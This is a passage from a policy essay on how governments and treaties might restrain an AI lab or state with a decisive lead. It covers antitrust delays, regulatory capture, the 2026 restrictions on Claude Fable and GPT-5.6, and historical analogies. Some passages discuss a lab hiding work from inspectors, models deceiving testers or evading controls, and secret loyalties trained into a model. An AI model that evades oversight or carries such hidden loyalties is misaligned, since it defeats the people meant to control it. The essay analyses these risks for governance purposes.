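The same ban might leave the army with worse weapons than a foreign rival's, so a government in an arms race would be reluctant to adopt it. The ban would also need to cover the lab's customers, because if a weapons company could rent the model to design and control its drones, the army would still depend on the lab through a contractor. A milder rule would require the armed forces to keep a second supplier for every important system. That would work while several labs were close in capability, but if one had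 a decisive lead, the second supplier's model might be a poor substitute in a war.

Political persuasion is harder to separate from a model's ordinary work. Inspectors could find a contract with a campaign, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could slightly favour a candidate in its everyday answers without one. The AT&T decree's ban on electronic publishing is of limited help here, because it relied on letting AT&T carry other people's information but not publish its own. A lab can't make that distinction, since its own model composes every answer.

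A workable ban would probably name specific conduct, such as selling targeted persuasion to campaigns, using private conversations to profile voters, or secretly instructing a model to favour a party. Auditors could check contracts and written instructions, though a bias trained into the model would be harder to find. In the United States, a broader ban on a lab's own political advocacy would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Limits on political donations have firmer precedent, since federal law already bars government contractors from contributing to candidates for federal office.

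## Could a government still enforce rules on a lab that had pulled ahead?

Sharing rules, price caps and break-ups work only if the lab obeys them. A leading lab today probably would. When the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off the same day, although it considered the order a mistake. A lab with a much longer lead would have more ways to escape control. It could finish its work before a court ruled, hide that work from inspectors, become too useful to punish, or help write the rules.

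### Lawsuits that outlast the product

Antitrust cases are slow even when the company never questions the court's authority.

| Case | Government sues | Judgment or settlement | Remedy | Months from lawsuit to remedy | Model generations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 (settlement) | January 1984 | 110 | 18 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | 54 | 9 |
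| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 59 | 10 |

The last column assumes a new generation every six months, roughly the time between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2, which led one index by early December. Some cases take even longer. The Justice Department dropped its suit against IBM after thirteen years.

The suit against Microsoft ended too late to help Netscape, whose web browser threatened the dominance of Windows. The suit was largely about Microsoft's campaign against Netscape, but Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL six months after the government sued. A judge ordered a break-up of Microsoft in June 2000 but suspended the order during the appeal, and the appeals court overturned it a year later. By the time of the final decree, Microsoft's browser had nearly the whole market.

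An AI lab could gain far more from such a delay. If AI made research ten times as fast, the lab would make as much progress during a one-year lawsuit as it would in a decade at today's pace.

In a monopoly case, the government spends most of its time proving that the company has a monopoly, that it broke the law and that the remedy would help. Officials who can issue an order first and defend it later move much faster, but they are also more likely to act on a misunderstanding, especially if they know little about what happens inside the lab.

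### What an inspector would need to see

Anyone standing beside a railway line could count the trains. Most of the evidence about a leading lab is inside the company. To judge whether the lab's lead was becoming dangerous, a regulator would need to know:

- what its best internal model can do, including a model still in training;
- how many people and AI agents use that model, and for what;
- how the lab divides its computing power between customers, experiments and training;
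- how much AI is speeding up the lab's research;
- whether any model has deceived its testers or got around its controls;
- what behaviour the lab trains into its models, and who can change it.

Total computing power is probably the easiest of these to estimate from outside, because data centres need visible buildings, chip deliveries and a lot of electricity. A model's hidden aims are the hardest, because even its developer may not know them.

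Rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation would miss much of this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses California's SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. The smaller one, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

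Automated AI research makes such thresholds even harder to apply. Suppose a large, regulated model discovers a more efficient design, and the lab uses that design to train a small model that is just as capable. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the small model counts, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. They also note that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, so a review just before release could come too late.

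Even with full access, the government might struggle to understand what it saw. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, but only under voluntary agreements with their developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies, writes in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, late June 2026) that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. Much of CAISI's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order for part of that spring and could not even talk to other agencies.

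Ball proposes that private auditors inspect the labs under a government licence. They could pay more than a federal agency, buy computing power quickly and perhaps use AI to monitor a lab continuously. At first they would mainly check whether each lab followed its own safety plan, and Ball concedes that criticism of this is legitimate. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a more limited measure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that companies would have to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. That would cover the item on the list that matters most for a runaway lead, but somebody would still have to check the companies' answers.

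### Relying on the leader for protection

Ajeya Cotra begins her argument in Planned Obsolescence by observing that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can find them. Auditors may soon need it to spot fraud that AI commits at great speed, and police may need AI-controlled drones to stop assassins who use them too. Eventually every army would need AI to protect it from every other army's AI.

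A government can accept that if several companies sell models of similar quality. But if one lab's lead suddenly widened, the government might have to buy protection against that lab from the lab itself. Cotra thinks that if the lab had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government.

A large lead in capability would let a lab defy a government only if the lab's AI were also so much better at attack that a weaker defender had no chance. Defenders have advantages that test scores don't measure, such as access to their own source code and the power to disconnect a network, so a government with a somewhat worse model might hold out for quite a while.

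The government would also have to be unable to use the lab's model without the lab's help. The US Navy buys all its aircraft carriers from a single shipyard, but the shipyard doesn't command them once they are at sea. Similarly, a government that kept a copy of the model on its own computers could keep using it if the lab withdrew its service. But the copy would become outdated, and it would carry any secret loyalty the lab had trained into it. No existing test can reliably rule out such a loyalty, so this risk seems to me the most worrying part of Cotra's argument.

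Dependence on a company can weaken enforcement long before anyone needs protection from that company, as it did when the Defense Department defended AT&T. If hospitals, banks and the tax office all ran on one lab's model, an official might hesitate to switch it off even to stop a serious offence.

### Who writes the rules

Economists call it *capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the five-year-old federal railroad commission. Olney reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would grow friendlier to the railroads as it aged.

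The federal framework for testing new AI models has already raised this concern. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that large companies had seen the rules while the government had largely left out open-source developers. The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the public didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

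Secret rules that only the big labs have read probably protect those labs from newcomers more than they help any one lab pull ahead. A regulator that depended on a single lab for its expertise would be more dangerous, because it might have to ask that lab which risks were real and whether the lab's rivals could be trusted with similar models.

Private auditors could have the same problem if the labs paid them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, and it approved accounts that turned out to be false. Ball was also about to join OpenAI when he proposed using the labs' own safety plans as the first standard for auditors. He disclosed this, and he had a sensible reason for starting there, which was that nobody else yet knows how to write better plans. But that lack of outside expertise also makes capture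 hard to avoid.

Competition limits regulatory capture, because rival companies want different things from the government. MCI complained to the government about AT&T, and Netscape complained about Microsoft. A lab with a decisive lead might have no rival strong enough for regulators to listen to.

### What the state still controls

A government has a great deal of power over a lab as long as the lab needs things the government can take away. The most basic of these are its data centres. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and the lab cannot move it quickly. Police can enter it, and officials can order the local utility to cut the power, although some sites have their own generators. The lab also needs new chips, bank accounts, building permits and courts that enforce its contracts. Its employees can go to prison for defying a court, and many would probably refuse to join an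 open fight with their own government.

In emergencies, governments have gone much further. The United States took control of the railroads in December 1917, using a wartime power Congress granted the year before, and kept it until March 1920. It also ran the telephone and telegraph companies for a year from August 1918. The owners complained about compensation but did not resist by force.

Emergency powers have limits. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress, and he gave the mills back. A government that wants the power to take over a lab should make sure the law already allows it.

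A long lead would weaken some of these powers sooner than others. If AI did most of the research, the lab would need fewer employees, so resignations would matter less. Copies of its models in another country would survive a raid at home. The lab would depend on electricity and chips for longer, because even a very capable AI needs them to run. But if the government also relied on the lab's models, cutting the power would hurt the government too.

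AI researchers often leave these powers out when they imagine the future. They picture a race between companies and hope that a careful one will win, and some choose an employer on that basis. But winning would not make anyone safe if a careless developer could build equally dangerous AI a month later, so the winner would have to stop everyone else in the world from building it. That would mean controlling governments, and it is hard to see why governments with armies would allow it.

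This is a strong objection to any plan in which a well-meaning lab quietly takes charge. It is less reassuring about a lab with bad intentions, because the government has to notice the threat while it can still act. In late 2025, according to Hyperdimensional, a draft presidential order dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". About seven months later, the same administration was restricting frontier models because of security fears. That is a quick reversal, but seven months might be too long if capabilities were increasing fast. A government might also see the lab as a valuable ally and use force to support it against foreign competitors, in which case nobody at home would be trying to restrain it.

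### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the government's power over leading labs. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company went ahead, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

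On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to comply but objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models.

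The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used a type of letter that tells a particular company it needs a licence for a specific export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on an individual frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules in the letter was about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The ban, however, applied to foreigners from every country.

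It is unclear whether using Fable counts as an export at all. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires the company to release the technology itself, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or code. The government could reply that a foreign lab can train its own model on Fable's answers. However, the same rules exempt finished software given to foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

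In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government plausibly had the authority to act, but found the facts unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

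Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on June 26, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".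 The White House then cleared a general release for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

Ball accepted that the dangers were real but criticised how the government handled them. He argued that it had created a licensing system without telling anybody how a company could get a licence, and that officials didn't know either. Labs earn back much of the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball also feared that limiting the best models to approved organisations would give more power to those who were already powerful, including the government.

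He expected officials to keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard, but they allowed both models out within weeks, before finishing even the secret framework. The system was less strict than he predicted, but it still lacked a clear test. A lab could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public could not tell whether officials had treated two labs equally.

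These events are good evidence that the US government could control what leading labs sold in 2026. It got a model available to hundreds of millions of people removed within hours, even though its legal theory was doubtful. Delay also helped the government, because Anthropic would have lost weeks of sales while it waited for a judge.

The evidence about a much larger lead is weaker. Neither company had much to gain from defying the government, and both had close competitors eager to take their customers. The government also gave up little by acting, since people who lost Fable could switch to an older Claude model or to another lab. And it learned of the problem from Amazon, which could test Fable only because Anthropic had released it.

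The restrictions also did not stop most internal research. Anthropic's American employees could still use Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 while most of its customers waited for access. A rule that only delays sales can therefore increase a lab's private advantage.

### A company with its own army

The English East India Company is probably the best historical example of a firm that acquired the powers of a state and still lost to its government. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. After winning the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it dominated Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

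Parliament got its first real chance to impose rules on the company when the company ran out of money. War was expensive, a famine in 1770 killed more than a million people in Bengal, and a banking crisis in 1772 made it hard to borrow. The company asked the government for help and received a £1.4 million loan. In return, the Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their letters about taxes, war and government.

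That gave ministers information but not much control. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, but King George III helped defeat it in the House of Lords. The India Act of 1784 was a compromise that let a government Board of Control read the company's papers and change its orders on political and military matters, while the directors kept control of its trade and most appointments. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company or had made fortunes in India, which made stronger action difficult.

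Distance still gave the company's men in India a great deal of freedom. A letter took about six months to arrive, so a governor-general could start and finish a war before a reply came from London. Although the 1784 Act condemned wars of conquest, Richard Wellesley fought several after he became governor-general in 1798, and greatly expanded British territory. The directors called him home in 1805, but Britain kept most of what he had conquered.

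Parliament took away the company's commercial privileges more gradually. In 1813 it opened trade with India to other British merchants, who had lobbied hard against the monopoly, but let the company keep its tea trade and its monopoly in China. In 1833 it ended all the company's trading but kept the company on as the administrator of British India. Shareholders gave up the business in exchange for a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, which Indian taxpayers funded.

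After much of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territory and armed forces to the Crown. The company had begun to tax Bengal ninety-three years earlier, and Parliament had taken nineteen of those years to create the Board of Control.

Parliament won largely because the company's power in India depended on people and money in Britain. Its directors, shareholders and much of its wealth were in London. Its British officers hoped to retire in Britain, and it relied on the Royal Navy and regiments of the king's troops. It had a huge army but no practical way to use it against the British government, whose weapons were at least as good.

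A frontier lab today is in a similar position to the East India Company, since it needs investors, employees and chips that are subject to the law. A decisive lead could change that, because an AI workforce has no families or pensions to lose and the lab's weapons might be better than the state's. Parliament could also take decades to act because the Company never threatened London, though people in India suffered from the delay.

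Parliament also had an advantage it didn't have to fight for, because the company's charter expired, usually after twenty years, and the directors had to ask for a new one each time. American labs don't need a renewable charter to train a frontier model.

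## What could bind a state that pulls ahead?

Parliament could make the East India Company apply for a new charter every twenty years, but no outside body has that power over a leading state, and no foreign court can send officers to close its data centres. Other countries can limit it only if it consents, if it needs something they control, or if they can credibly threaten to hurt it. A growing lead makes each of these conditions harder to meet, because the leader gains less from a deal, can replace more of its imports and can defend itself better.

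### The four tools without a regulator

Between states, mandated access would mean a treaty duty to share AI models or the income from them. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea included similar duties for deep-seabed mining. Companies would have had to sell their technology to an international enterprise on fair terms and pay fees to an international authority. The United States, home to some of the most advanced companies, refused to join. Other countries dropped the technology duty in 1994 to persuade it to join, but the Senate still did not ratify the treaty.

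Structural separation would mean moving the most dangerous stages of AI development from national governments to an international body. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946.

For a state, the equivalent of a line-of-business restriction would be a treaty ban on particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Great powers have broken arms treaties and withdrawn from them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and ran a huge secret programme to make them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when no other state matched its power, after giving the required six months' notice. A ban on AI uses would also be harder to check than a missile base, which satellites can photograph, because a model that can be used to plan deliveries can also be used to plan an attack.

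Rate regulation has almost no counterpart between states. Importing countries could tax the leader's AI services or bargain as a group, but neither would help much if the leader didn't need their money or didn't export its best models.

### A plan for international ownership

Only the United States had atomic weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world could control them. Two of the consultants ran utilities, David Lilienthal as chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and Chester Barnard as president of New Jersey Bell. A third was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians call their proposal the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who supervised the work.

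Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, saw little hope in a treaty that banned bombs and relied on inspectors. Countries would still compete for uranium, they argued, and inspectors who ran no plants would soon know too little to recognise new ways of cheating. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own and run every dangerous stage of atomic energy production and license the rest. A national government that ran a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it gave.

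| Stage in the 1946 plan | Who would run it | Loose parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The Authority | Making advanced chips |
| Enriching uranium and producing plutonium | The Authority | Running the largest training centres |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Research on the most dangerous capabilities |
| Small research reactors, medical uses, some power stations | Countries and companies, under licence | Serving finished models, small experiments |

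The Authority would also have become a big electricity supplier, because making fuel for the licensed power stations would have produced about one kilowatt as a by-product for every kilowatt the stations generated.

Part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. The consultants thought they could "denature" fuel so that a country could burn it in a reactor but not easily make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that this isn't really possible. AI has a similar problem. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

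The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they were in, so it would have spread them across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. Other countries would also have had some time to respond. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a country might need twelve months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. A government that seized a data centre with a working model inside could start using the model the same day.

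The consultants tried to protect the United States during the changeover. The country could keep making bombs until a later stage, and its plants would stay on American soil, so it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed. A committee under Acheson estimated that the first disclosures of secret information would save a capible rival at most a year of a five-year effort. The consultants also expected the monopoly to fade within five to twenty years, so they were asking the country to trade away an advantage it would lose anyway.

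### Each side wanted the other to move first

Baruch, a financier, made the plan tougher before presenting it in June 1946. In his speech, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

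Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

The American plan began with a survey of uranium, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States gave up very little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its uranium resources and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to reveal both and then wait while Washington decided whether to continue. Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved.

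The Soviet position on inspection softened slightly that autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The proposal may have been mainly a debating move, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Energy Department, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

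Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have helped them plan an attack. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their shrinking army could not defend Europe, and they expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry too backward and its uranium too poor for quick success. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which is how long the monopoly lasted.

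The United States got less from its monopoly than these officials hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, turned to cooperation in late 1945 partly because the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations with the Soviets. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could threaten western Europe without any. So a follower can restrain a leader with a threat in a different field, at least for a while. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. A follower with enough AI to be safe this year might therefore not have enough next year.

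### What happened to Britain

Britain, an ally that had helped create the bomb, had something close to a legal veto over its use. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which Brown describes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, Britain and the United States pooled their work and promised not to use the weapon against an enemy without each other's consent.

The agreement broke down soon after the war. In April 1946 Britain proposed a basis for further cooperation. According to a State Department record, the American side objected, with Canadian support, because the proposal would change the Quebec terms and the three governments would have to report it under the UN Charter. In August Truman signed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic information with every other country from January 1, 1947. According to the UK Defence Journal, the American government regarded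 the Quebec agreement as a promise by Roosevelt's administration alone. Roosevelt had also kept it secret from Congress, so many of those who voted for the act didn't know the agreement existed.

A week after the Act took effect, British ministers decided to build their own bomb. According to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2022), Prime Minister Clement Attlee had pressed Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and got little beyond soothing replies. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States take two years' supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for limited technical information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

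Britain's uranium gave it some leverage, but its ability to manage alone gave it more. The McMahon Act also shows how easily a domestic law can cut off allies. The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable also cut off allies, on a smaller scale, because it covered British and Canadian citizens.

### Why a victor might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after major wars, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives an influential explanation of why a leading state might accept limits. A victor is unusually powerful but expects its advantage to shrink, so it offers weaker states a bargain. It gives them a say in shared institutions and promises not to dominate or abandon them, and in return they accept an order that suits the victor. If the institutions are hard to leave, the order can last after the victor's power declines.

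In a review, Roland (2003) quotes Ikenberry's view that stable orders are "those that have low returns to power and high returns to institutions". On this view, an order is stable only if winning one contest does not let the winner take everything.

A small example shows how much depends on the leader's expectations. Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth each decade. If they fight over it, they destroy 20 units and split the other 80 in proportion to their power. The leader starts with 60% of the power, so it could take 48 units by force. A treaty that splits the wealth equally gives it 50, so it signs. Its choice in the next decade depends on how its power has changed.

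| Leader's share of power in the second decade | What it could take by force | What the treaty gives it | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 50 | Yes |
| 60% | 48 | 50 | Yes |
| 90% | 72 | 50 | No |

A declining leader gains most from the treaty, and the others keep it too because they could take only 48 units by force. The treaty fails once the leader's share of power passes 62.5%. If leaving also cost the leader 15 units in lost trade and trust, the treaty would hold until that share reached about 81%, so a leader with 90% would still leave. The others could persuade that leader to stay by offering it 60 units, but the treaty would then reflect the leader's power more than limit it.

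The end of the Cold War offers a partial test, because American power grew relative to everyone else's when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many theorists expected American alliances to weaken without a common enemy. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry argues that they lasted because institutions bind their members in ways those theorists overlooked. The United States stayed in NATO, but it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. The invasion fits Schweller's doubts, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), about whether such institutions effectively limit a dominant power.

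The United States in the 1990s still wanted its allies' bases, markets and soldiers. A state that expected AI to supply its workers, weapons and research would have less reason to seek its allies' goodwill. Ikenberry's bargain is therefore much more attractive to a leader that expects rivals to catch up than to one that expects its lead to help it pull further ahead, as in RAND's model.

### A jointly owned AI project

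Some proposals would share control before anyone pulls decisively ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence soon reaches superintelligence. The project's board would decide which instructions the AI obeyed and could change them later. If the AI gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would become a world government that nobody had voted for.

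A company is the least likely to get that far because its government can take it over, but nobody could take over a government's own project. Forethought therefore favours a project run by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one government turned authoritarian. It presents these ideas as tentative reasons to weigh against others.

Dividing the votes is awkward. If each person had one vote, a country could gain control by growing its population, perhaps by copying digital citizens. One vote per country would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed, weighted share of the votes, under an explicitly temporary agreement with a set date for renegotiation.

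In 1964, eleven countries set up Intelsat, which launched the first commercial communications satellites. Under its interim rules, each country's votes matched its investment, and Comsat, a private company, held the American share of 61%. That would have let the United States decide everything alone, so important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% at the start. New members could together take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking every founder's share in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than about 50.6%. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40% of the votes.

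Intelsat is encouraging because the United States gave up its majority even though it was the leader. But it could not have run a profitable global network without foreign governments, which controlled the ground stations needed at the other end of international calls. With AI, once it had the chips, it could run a model without anyone's help. The Soviet Union, the main rival, also stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite organisation in 1971.

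Member countries' votes would restrain an AI project only if the host country couldn't ignore them. If the data centres were all in Texas, the United States could lose a vote, send in troops and keep the model. Spreading the data centres across member countries, as the 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants, would leave the other members with working copies of the model, but it would also give spies more places to steal it.

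A joint project could be harder for outsiders to restrain than a national one. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain, leaving fewer countries able to threaten it. Forethought would accept leaving most countries out, partly because the United States would never agree to global democracy. It also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion would add only about two more. This argument is unlikely to reassure people in the excluded countries, and Forethought warns that their governments might steal the model or attack the project. It would offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

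### The United States and China in 2026

The historian Niall Ferguson compares the present to the years of the American atomic monopoly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 projection that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants the restrictions, so the figure is partly an argument for them. Epoch AI counted the AI supercomputers it could identify in 2025 and found that the United States had about 75% of their computing power and China 15%, a ratio of five to one.

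Even an eleven-to-one lead in computing power need not mean a large gap between the best models, because performance rises much more slowly than computing power. But the leader can run eleven times as many copies of an equally demanding model, all searching for software flaws or doing research at once. Its AI could therefore get much more work done even if its best model scores only slightly higher on tests.

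China has advantages too. It generates more electricity than the United States, builds data centres faster, and has a near monopoly on materials such as gallium and germanium. Its best open-weight models trail the leading public ones by only a few months, but Chinese leaders may still worry about models the United States keeps private. Ferguson notes that Anthropic expected others to take six to 18 months to match Mythos.

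Allied suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC could in theory restrain the United States. Forethought suggests that countries could threaten to withhold chip-making parts unless the leader shared its model. But Taiwan depends on American protection, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could threaten to withhold them in return. So far, the Netherlands has used its position mainly to help the United States, by refusing since 2019 to let ASML sell those machines to China.

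Ferguson thinks China might target the supply of chips. Without invading Taiwan, it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to stop it. The old threat to destroy TSMC's factories in response is less believable when the American lead depends on chips from those factories.

To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants an arms control agreement in which the two countries stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. The Soviets put off serious limits until they had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China needs a deal now because it is behind and vulnerable. That may give China a reason to talk, but the leader also needs a reason to offer terms a follower could accept, which was the difficulty in 1946. Ferguson's answer is that American power has limits. In the 2026 war, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone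 attacks, and by June the US Navy had not found an acceptable way to reopen it by force.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that can't persuade the leader to stop might be able to sabotage its AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would do this to any state that tried to dominate them through AI, and that the threat would deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying and secretly tampering with training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it.

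Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make accidents less likely by saying clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. The approach needs no treaty or trust, which is a big advantage between hostile governments.

Threatening sabotage requires a rival to notice the danger in time. Automated AI research is harder to spot than a missile launch because it can happen inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. If the leader needed six months to turn faster research into a good defence against sabotage, a rival that took five months to notice would have one month to act. The leader could also hide copies of its model in many places. These difficulties give a nervous rival a reason to attack early, perhaps after mistaking a commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

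Sabotage probably works best while countries are close in AI capability, when each can damage the other's data centres and a delay of a few months could change who is ahead. Against a state already far ahead, sabotage might achieve little and provoke a war the attacker would lose.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would rather see the United States and its allies win than see them constrained. In Situational Awareness, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival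 could use them.

He calls a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful". If a few months' lead could decide everything, each side would fear that the other was about to break the agreement, and would want to break it first. A comfortable lead would also give democracies time to be careful.

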